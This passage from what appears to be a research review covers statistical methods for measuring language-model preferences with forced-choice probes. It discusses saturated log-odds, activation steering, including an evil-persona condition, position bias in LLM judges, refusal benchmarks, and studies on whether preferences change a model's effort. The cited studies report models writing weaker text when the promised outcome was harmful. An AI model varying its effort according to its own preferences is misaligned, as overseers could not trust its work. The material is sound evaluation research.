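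The result depended heavily on the mix of tasks. In an earlier sample of mostly harmless pairs, lowering a task seemed to have two to three times the effect of raising it. After the researchers balanced the sample, this difference remained only in the harmless pairs. When one or both tasks were harmful, raising and lowering had nearly equal effects. The total range was about 0.5 for every type of pair, so a study that only raised tasks would have found almost no effect on harmless pairs and a gain of roughly 0.25 on the others.

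A test with a different persona supports the researchers' explanation. They told Gemma to act as an evil character, which disliked constructive tasks. Adding the vector to one of two harmless tasks then raised that task's share of choices above 0.7. The tasks now started from a lower value and had room to rise.

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the same method moved choices by at most 0.06 at its usual strength. The researchers measured completed tasks instead of token probabilities, so a moderate shift on very uneven pairs could have gone unnoticed. But steering up to 40 times as strongly did not produce a clear increase, which makes a hidden effect unlikely.

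### Whether an intervention adds a constant

Comparing log-odds across baselines is most useful if an intervention shifts each item's log-odds by about the same amount. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives such a shift for a simplified language model. In that model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor before rescaling, so the log-odds between two answer letters change in proportion to the steering strength, whatever their starting value.

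Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar formula on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 answers from a persona such as a narcissist. Their formula for the log-odds of answering as the persona would is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1 − α)

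Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of example answers, and the researchers fit the other four values to the data. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The formula failed when steering was too strong, and it describes averages over many questions better than it describes individual questions.

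This correlation compares probabilities, so it tests the formula only weakly near 0 and 1. If the formula predicted log-odds of 6 where the true value was 9, the probability would be off by only 0.002.

Yu and colleagues built a vector to favour correct answers and applied it to Gemma-3-4B. The vector favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when that answer was wrong. A constant shift cannot explain this result, but multiplying the log-odds would have this effect. A factor of 1.5, for example, turns 2 into 3 and −2 into −3.

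A researcher can tell the two patterns apart by plotting each item's change in log-odds against its baseline log-odds. A constant shift gives a flat line, and multiplication gives a sloping line through the origin. If the line slopes, saturated items will change more in log-odds than close ones, and a single average would again depend on which items were chosen.

### Raising the temperature

When the provider returns only sampled answers, the researcher may still be able to make a saturated item more informative by raising the temperature T. For a one-letter answer,

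log-odds at temperature T = original log-odds / T

Dividing the log-odds by a positive temperature T keeps their sign, so the same option stays more likely. At T = 2, log-odds of 4.6 become 2.3, and the choice probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The less likely letter now appears about nine times in a hundred answers instead of once. The researcher estimates the log-odds from these answers and multiplies by T to recover the original value.

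The multiplication also magnifies the sampling error. Writing p(T) for the choice probability at temperature T, the Fisher information that one answer gives about the original log-odds is

p(T) · (1 − p(T)) / T²

| Original probability | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

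For an item with a choice probability of 0.99, sampling at temperature 2 instead of 1 about doubles the information per answer, so estimating the log-odds with a standard error of 0.5 takes roughly 190 answers instead of 400. For an item at 0.5, the same setting discards three quarters of the information. Temperature 2 breaks even at a probability of about 0.965. The best temperature for any saturated item makes the less likely letter appear about 8% of the time.

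A higher temperature also makes stray tokens, meaning any other than "A" and "B", more common. Suppose they have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 at T = 1, spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. At T = 2 they would make up about 74% of the output. The researcher can discard them without changing the ratio of "A" to "B", but still has to pay for them. If the total were 2 in 10 million, the most that Kang recorded, they would make up about 11%.

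The division by T holds only when the model answers without reasoning first. Otherwise, a higher temperature also changes the reasoning, and the share of final answers no longer follows the formula. Some current models do not let users set the temperature.

### Rounding and missing tokens

Large log-odds depend on the exact probability of a very unlikely letter, which low-precision arithmetic can distort. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. If the two logits lie in that range, rounding can change their difference by up to 0.125, more than half of the 0.2 that *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering* counts as effective. The format also has no value between 0.996 and 1, so a probability of 0.999 becomes exactly 1 and its log-odds become infinite. Researchers can avoid infinite log-odds by subtracting the two logits, or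 the logarithms of the two probabilities, instead of computing 1 − p.

Compressing a model's weights has a different effect because it changes the model. Shi stored the weights at 4-bit precision and did not repeat the experiments at full precision, so the measured shifts may not match those of the uncompressed models.

When the losing letter is missing from a provider's list of top tokens, the researcher gets only a lower limit on the log-odds. If "A" has a probability of 0.999 and the last token listed has 0.00002, the log-odds of "A" over "B" are at least 10.8. Lower limits from before and after an intervention don't show whether the log-odds rose or fell.

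### What the letters measure

Yu and colleagues prove that the logit difference equals the log of the ratio of the two complete answers' probabilities, provided that each label is a single token and that emitting it commits the model to the option. A reply that begins "A difficult choice" breaks the second condition, as does a reply that names one option and then argues for the other. At log-odds of 8, the losing letter has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, so even if such replies are rare, they can account for most of that probability. The researcher can estimate how common they are by letting the model finish a sample of its replies.

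Small log-odds may also reflect a model's trouble with the forced-choice format rather than a weak preference. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, asked 17 models which of two sentences stressed the right word for its context. Pasternak added the log probabilities of choosing each sentence over both orders, which picks the same winner as averaging the log-odds. The smaller models did worse on this forced choice than on a direct comparison of the sentences' probabilities, where every model beat chance. They had learned something about stress that their choice between "A" and "B" did not reveal.

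Very large log-odds raise the opposite doubt. Log-odds of 8 and 12 correspond to probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.999994. The gap could mean that one preference is stronger, or only that the model is less likely to emit a stray letter in one prompt than in the other. Suppose the model ignores the options with a small probability ε and then picks either letter equally often:

p = (1 − ε) · σ(v) + ε/2

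With ε = 0.0006, a preference of v = 12 gives measured log-odds of only 8.1, which is about the maximum for a preference of any strength.

### Checking whether extreme log-odds are graded

Titration is one way to find such a ceiling. In the invented choice between a well and a vaccination programme, the indifference point was 60 children and the slope was 2, so each doubling of the number of children should add 1.4 to the log-odds. The researcher keeps doubling the number well past the point where the choice saturates and checks whether the log-odds keep rising. The last column uses ε = 0.0006.

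| Children protected | Log-odds without a ceiling | Log-odds with stray letters |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,200 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2,400 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| 4,800 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| 9,600 | 10.2 | 8.0 |

If the readings level off as in the last column, the researcher should treat anything above about 7 as "at least 7" and not compare such items with each other. The format may cause the levelling-off, or the model's preference may stop strengthening with additional children once the number is large. Repeating the titration with a different pair of options helps to separate the two causes. A ceiling caused by the format should appear at about the same log-odds for both pairs, whereas one caused by the preference would depend on what the options offer.

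For items without a quantity, the researcher can instead check whether log-odds add up along a chain of options, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. If the language model prefers x to y with log-odds of 3 and y to z with log-odds of 4, it should prefer x to z with log-odds of 7. The researcher can use such sums to predict the log-odds of saturated items from less extreme ones and see where the predictions start to fail. Measured values that fall further below the predictions as the gaps between options grow suggest a ceiling. Scattered errors suggest that the options don't lie on a single scale, in which case even accurate log-odds for x and z are a poor guide to how either compares with other options.

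## What close choices reveal and what they leave out

Researchers who can read token probabilities can still measure saturated items, but those who rely on sampled answers have good reason to look for close choices. However, a small bias can reverse these choices, and they may be a poor guide to what a model usually does.

### How much one answer reveals

Let c be 1 if the model picks x and 0 if it picks the other option. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is

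c · ln(p) + (1 − c) · ln(1 − p)

where p = σ(v). As v rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of this expression with respect to v simplifies to c − p. Fisher information is the variance of that slope. Since c is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise,

information about v in one answer = p(1 − p)

After n answers, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)).

| Choice probability | Information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 |
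|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 404 |

An item at 0.99 needs about 25 times as many answers as one at 0.5. The loss is small near the middle, so adjusting an item from 0.6 to exactly 0.5 helps little.

These figures apply to the log-odds. The standard error of the choice probability is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. With 100 answers, it is 0.05 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Close items are best for measuring how strong a preference is, but a researcher who only wants to know how often the model will pick an option gets a smaller error on a lopsided item.

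If an intervention is expected to push choices in a known direction, the best starting probability is slightly on the other side of 0.5. A shift of +2 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 by 0.38, but raises 0.27 by 0.46 because that shift crosses the steepest part of the logistic curve.

### Two targets for a titration

A titration has to estimate both the indifference point and the slope. Answers collected exactly at the indifference point contribute nothing to the slope, because the log-odds there are zero however steep the curve is. A D-optimal design solves this by making the joint uncertainty about the two values as small as possible. Suppose half the answers come from an item with log-odds η and half from one with log-odds −η. Each answer carries information proportional to p(1 − p) about the location of the curve and to p(1 − p) · η² about its slope, where p is the choice probability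 at η. The D-optimal design maximises the product

[p(1 − p)]² · η²

Setting the derivative to zero gives η · (2p − 1) = 1. The solution is η = 1.543, as Atkinson and Woods (2015) report in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, so the two items should have choice probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.82. According to *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009), two symmetric points are also optimal under the normal curve of Thurstone's model. The same calculation for that model gives choice probabilities of about 0.13 and 0.87.

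In the choice between a well and a vaccination programme, with an indifference point of 60 children and a slope of 2, the best two values are 28 and 130 children. The earlier grid of five values from 15 to 240 is 89% as efficient, so its 200 answers give as much information as about 179 answers at the best two values. The grid may still be the better choice because, as Atkinson and Woods point out, a design with only as many points as unknowns gives no way to check the model. Two values could not reveal a curve that levels off early.

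The best values also depend on the slope, which the researcher does not know in advance. Atkinson and Woods calculate that if the true slope is four times steeper than assumed, the design is only 5.7% efficient, because the choice probabilities for the two items are saturated at about 0.002 and 0.998. If it is four times shallower, efficiency is 41.5%. A researcher who is unsure of the slope should therefore start with values near the middle and move outwards as answers come in. For experiments that vary several quantities at once, Atkinson and Woods suggest keeping the probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85.

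### Utility balance in surveys of people

Market researchers have long debated the value of close choices. In conjoint analysis, they estimate how much people value each feature of a product by asking them to choose between versions with different features. Researchers traditionally designed these surveys as if no feature affected people's choices. Huber and Zwerina (1996) showed in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* that surveys are more efficient when designers start with a reasonable guess at the real values. With such a guess, they can pair products that people like about equally (utility balance). In *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, Kanninen (2002) derived D-optimal surveys that use one feature to steer the choice probabilities, much as a titration varies the number of children.

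Hauser and Toubia (2005) criticised one popular use of the idea in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*. In adaptive conjoint analysis, a program uses a person's earlier answers to find the pair of products that looks most evenly matched, then asks the person to rate how much better one is than the other. When the program picks the most balanced-looking pair from many, some of the apparent balance usually comes from errors in the earlier answers. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

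In a simulation with 1,000 respondents, the method overestimated the least valued feature by 18% and the most valued by 12%. The bias disappeared when Hauser and Toubia redrew the errors so that the errors no longer influenced which question came next. In a real survey about laptop bags, estimated values averaged 42% higher for the 80 people who got adaptive questions than for the 88 who got a fixed set, although some of that gap may reflect differences between the groups.

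The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of answers. Huber and Zwerina studied choices, where an evenly matched pair makes each answer more informative. Ratings on a scale can have the same random error whether the products are close or far apart, and in that case an evenly matched pair is no more informative. Hauser and Toubia recommend choice questions as one way to avoid the problem.

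A forced-choice probe can produce either choices or data that are more like ratings. Sampled letters are choices, so including close items makes the estimates more precise. Log-odds computed from token probabilities are more like ratings, and using them to find the closest pairs adds little statistical precision. It also risks the winner's curse, because quirks of wording, like a respondent's errors, can make a pair look closer than it is. Measuring the selected pairs again with new paraphrases protects against this.

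### Biases matter most when the choice is close

LLM judges show the most position bias when two responses are similar in quality, according to earlier work reviewed in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for the bias with pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 gave to the same question, and most judges favoured whichever answer came first. Brocai and Becker also found more position bias between texts of similar quality when models compared school texts.

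A fixed bias is enough to produce this pattern. *BayesJudge* estimates position terms of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second summary. If these terms add to the log-odds as b does, moving an option from the unfavoured to the favoured slot would raise its choice probability by the amounts in this table.

| Preference v | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
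|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

An overall average can miss position effects on individual questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first response on 17 of 29 questions, a split that chance could easily produce. Yet 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position effect. The effects probably ran in different directions and partly cancelled out. If so, a single b could not correct them all.

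Position bias on close pairs can also make preferences look inconsistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* measured how often models' choices formed cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, with the order of the options randomised in each trial. Among 20 models choosing which question to answer, cycles were rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67). After the researchers excluded seven models with strong position biases, the correlation among models choosing occupational tasks was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. They regard a model as incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from its preferences. A researcher measuring values has to separate the two, because averaging over both orders would remove many of the cycles that position bias creates.

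Averaging the log-odds over both orders removes a constant position bias but leaves a wording bias w. If the model's preference v is 0.4 and w is −0.9, a researcher with enough answers will estimate the log-odds precisely as −0.5 and wrongly conclude that the model prefers the other option. When it matters which option the model prefers, an item with a choice probability of 0.8 can be a better target than one at 0.5. Each answer provides 64% as much information about the log-odds, but only a wording bias above 1.4 could have created the apparent preference.

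### Close items are a selected sample

Close items may cover only a small part of a model's preferences. Based on the spreads implied by Denney and DiGiuseppe's comparisons of political parties, the choice probability would fall between 0.2 and 0.8 for about 8% of random pairs with GPT-6 Luna and 33% with Qwen3.8-27B. A probe restricted to these pairs would make the two models look equally undecided, although Luna has a clear preference in almost all pairs. It would also omit both models' strongest preferences. Reporting how many candidate items were close, and which option won in the others, puts the selected items in context.

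A probability near 0.5 can also be an average of strong preferences that point in opposite directions. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, then modelled the choices as a mixture of rankings, each with some chance of a random pick. A single ranking was enough to describe the choices of Gemma 4 31B, while describing those of DeepSeek-R1 14B took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings, and human answers to such dilemmas took 2.6. The DeepSeek figure is less certain because, in simulated data, the method worked well with up to four rankings and less well with five.

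An item with an average choice probability of 0.5 can look ideal and still respond to an intervention like a saturated item. Suppose a model follows one ranking half the time and another ranking the rest of the time. It picks x with probability 0.99 under the first and 0.01 under the second. An intervention that adds 1 to the log-odds under both rankings raises the average from 0.50 to only 0.51. If the model instead had a single weak preference and always picked x with probability 0.5, the same intervention would raise that probability to 0.73.

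### When sweetening changes the question

When a researcher improves an option until the choice is close, that improvement becomes part of what the item measures. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. An AI system has to choose the pot with more money but may prefer red. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds 200, only a strong preference does.

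Here the extra money determines how much bias the item can detect, which helps if the researcher wants to measure the bias in money. When the item is about values, the sweetener can change what is being tested. Suppose a model prefers honesty to sparing someone's feelings. The researcher could balance the choice by adding that the lie would also save the person's job, but the item would then compare honesty with saving a job.

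Balancing the same choice with two unrelated sweeteners can show whether the result depends on the sweetener. Suppose it takes ten times as much money to outweigh one promise as another, but the same number of hours of volunteer work to outweigh either. The amounts then depend on how each promise combines with the sweetener, so neither money nor hours can serve as a general measure of how much the model values keeping its word.

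### Comparing models that need different items

Suppose one model is indifferent between the well and the vaccination programme at 60 children and another at 600, both with a slope of 2. On an item with 60 children, the first model picks the programme with a probability of 0.5 and the second with a probability of only 0.01. If each model gets its own close item, both score 0.5 and the probabilities no longer show the tenfold difference. The researcher should compare the indifference points, which are in the same units for both models.

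When there is no amount to vary, researchers can use anchor items, which every model answers. They estimate each anchor's position on a common scale, hold those positions fixed, and place new models or items relative to them. In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, for example, Wang and colleagues have nine reference models answer each new item to link it to the existing scale. Anchors that are saturated for a model give only a rough limit on its position, so the set must be broad enough to include some close choices for each model.

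A common scale also assumes that each item measures the same thing in every model. Psychologists check this by testing for differential item functioning, in which groups answer an item differently even when their members have matching overall scores. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using results from 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. They divided the models into three bands by overall tendency to refuse, then compared OpenAI's models (21 in total) with Anthropic's (11 in total) within each band. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference.

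Models from the two developers still responded differently to a handful of requests. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models separately on direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. A separate scale for each type of request also predicted held-out results better than any single scale (log loss of 0.258 against 0.322). The original differences may therefore have come from combining several kinds of refusal into one score, though Stewart and colleagues do not rule out real differences between developers. They also think 21 and 11 models, many of them related, are too few to justify more elaborate methods that select anchors for each group.

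In a study of values, an item that behaves differently across models may be the most interesting result. Suppose two models agree on most trade-offs between money and human welfare but differ tenfold when animals are involved. Deleting the animal items would make the scale neater but discard the finding. It is better to leave these items out of the anchor set and report them separately.

### Items that should be saturated

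Some choices should not be close. If one option is to help someone poison a water supply, a choice probability of 0.5 would be a serious failure, and 0.9999 for the other option is the intended result. Rewriting such an item to bring the probabilities closer together would change the study into a search for the conditions under which the model's rule against helping fails.

A saturated item can still show that a model has begun breaking a rule more often, but it gives little warning beforehand. Suppose a model follows a rule with probability 0.999 and an update lowers this to 0.95. A researcher who samples 100 answers and raises an alarm at two or more violations will catch the drop 96% of the time, with about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The same test would almost certainly miss a fall in the log-odds of following the rule from 12 to 7, because the model would still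 follow it with probability 0.999.

Unanimous answers also tell us only about the kind of prompts tested. Three thousand answers to one wording, with no violations, put the violation rate for that wording below about 1 in 1,000. One answer to each of 3,000 wordings, sampled at random from realistic requests, puts the same limit on the average rate across such requests, which is usually more useful. Even then, a rate just under the limit could mean nearly 1,000 violations in a million conversations.

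Saturated items are poor at ranking models. Stewart and colleagues considered four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety, a benchmark suite. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, at 0.67, had enough variation for their analysis. The high pass rates are good news about those requests, but they do not show that the models are equally safe. Including saturated sets in an overall score can also hide differences between models. If two models are equal on three sets and differ by 0.20 on the fourth, their averages across all four differ by only 0.05.

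### Reading the transcripts of saturated items

When models write out their work, the transcripts from a saturated benchmark may contain information that the scores don't. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of easy items that models had solved could predict how models would do on harder ones. The researchers grouped models by the half-year they appeared in and used each group to make predictions about the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three most capable models in the earlier group had all solved it. Every transcript they used ended in a correct answer, so any useful information had to come from how the models reached it.

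The best method had an LLM judge compare transcripts from two models at a time. Its mean squared error was 0.26 for 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group had an error 5.3 times as high, and scoring transcripts one at a time gave an error of 1.01. Hiding the models' reasoning made the error of the pairwise predictions three to four times as high in every field except mathematics, where the increase was not significant.

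In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models released in early 2025. To measure preferences, it would need more than a one-letter answer. A researcher could ask models to explain their choices and have judges compare how decisive the explanations sound, but a fluent explanation may not reflect how strong the preference is. The researcher would also have no harder items with known answers to check the result against.

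### Whether forced choices predict other behaviour

An item can be close, balanced and precisely measured and still have little to do with what the model does elsewhere. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices predict their other behavior. They had five leading models choose between the entities in all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities, five times per pair with the order balanced, and used each model's choices to rank the entities. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities should receive a donation. The ranking from each model's advice correlated with the ranking from its choices at 0.94 to 0.98.

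This advice closely resembles the original probe, since it is another choice between the same two entities. When the models had to divide 100,000 dollars among 36 entities, the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. Even without instructions to act on their preferences, the models tended to refuse more often when asked about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

As with utilities measured under two wordings, a high correlation is compatible with frequent disagreement on close pairs. Under the same assumptions as in that example (a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.95), a pair with a choice probability of 0.7 in the probe would have the same favourite in the advice only about 74% of the time. So results like these are much weaker evidence that a calibrated set of close items will predict individual recommendations.

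Preferences predicted work quality far less well. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one showed a weak opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relationship. The researchers found no effect in longer agentic tasks.

*AI Revealed Preferences* ties choice more closely to behaviour by making models carry out the task they pick. The researchers also let 20 models write freely, turned some of the results into questions that would prompt similar writing, and offered these alongside real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing, which suggests that forced choices reflect something about what models do when unconstrained. But the study also found that models prefer well-written prompts, so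 part of this preference may be due to the machine-written questions being better written than those from Quora users.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure tendencies such as risk aversion, after pushing six families of models towards one extreme or the other. They also found that estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and that adding measures of capability improved the predictions. Because the researchers induced the tendencies, the results are weaker evidence about the smaller differences that models show without being pushed.

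The clearest negative result comes from Zhou and Ackerman. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as countries and political policies, and the fits predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imagined competition. Winning would bring about an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared the two texts.

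Text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of 8,400 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The models could produce better work, since text written under instructions to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against text from the ordinary prompt. They also responded to the promised outcome when it was plainly harmful, and the text they wrote then won only 40.5% of comparisons against text from a prompt that promised nothing. A lack of preference in the probe cannot explain the null result, because the outcomes came from opposite ends of rankings that predicted the models' choices well. Better-calibrated items would have measured those rankings more precisely but would not have made them better predictors of effort.
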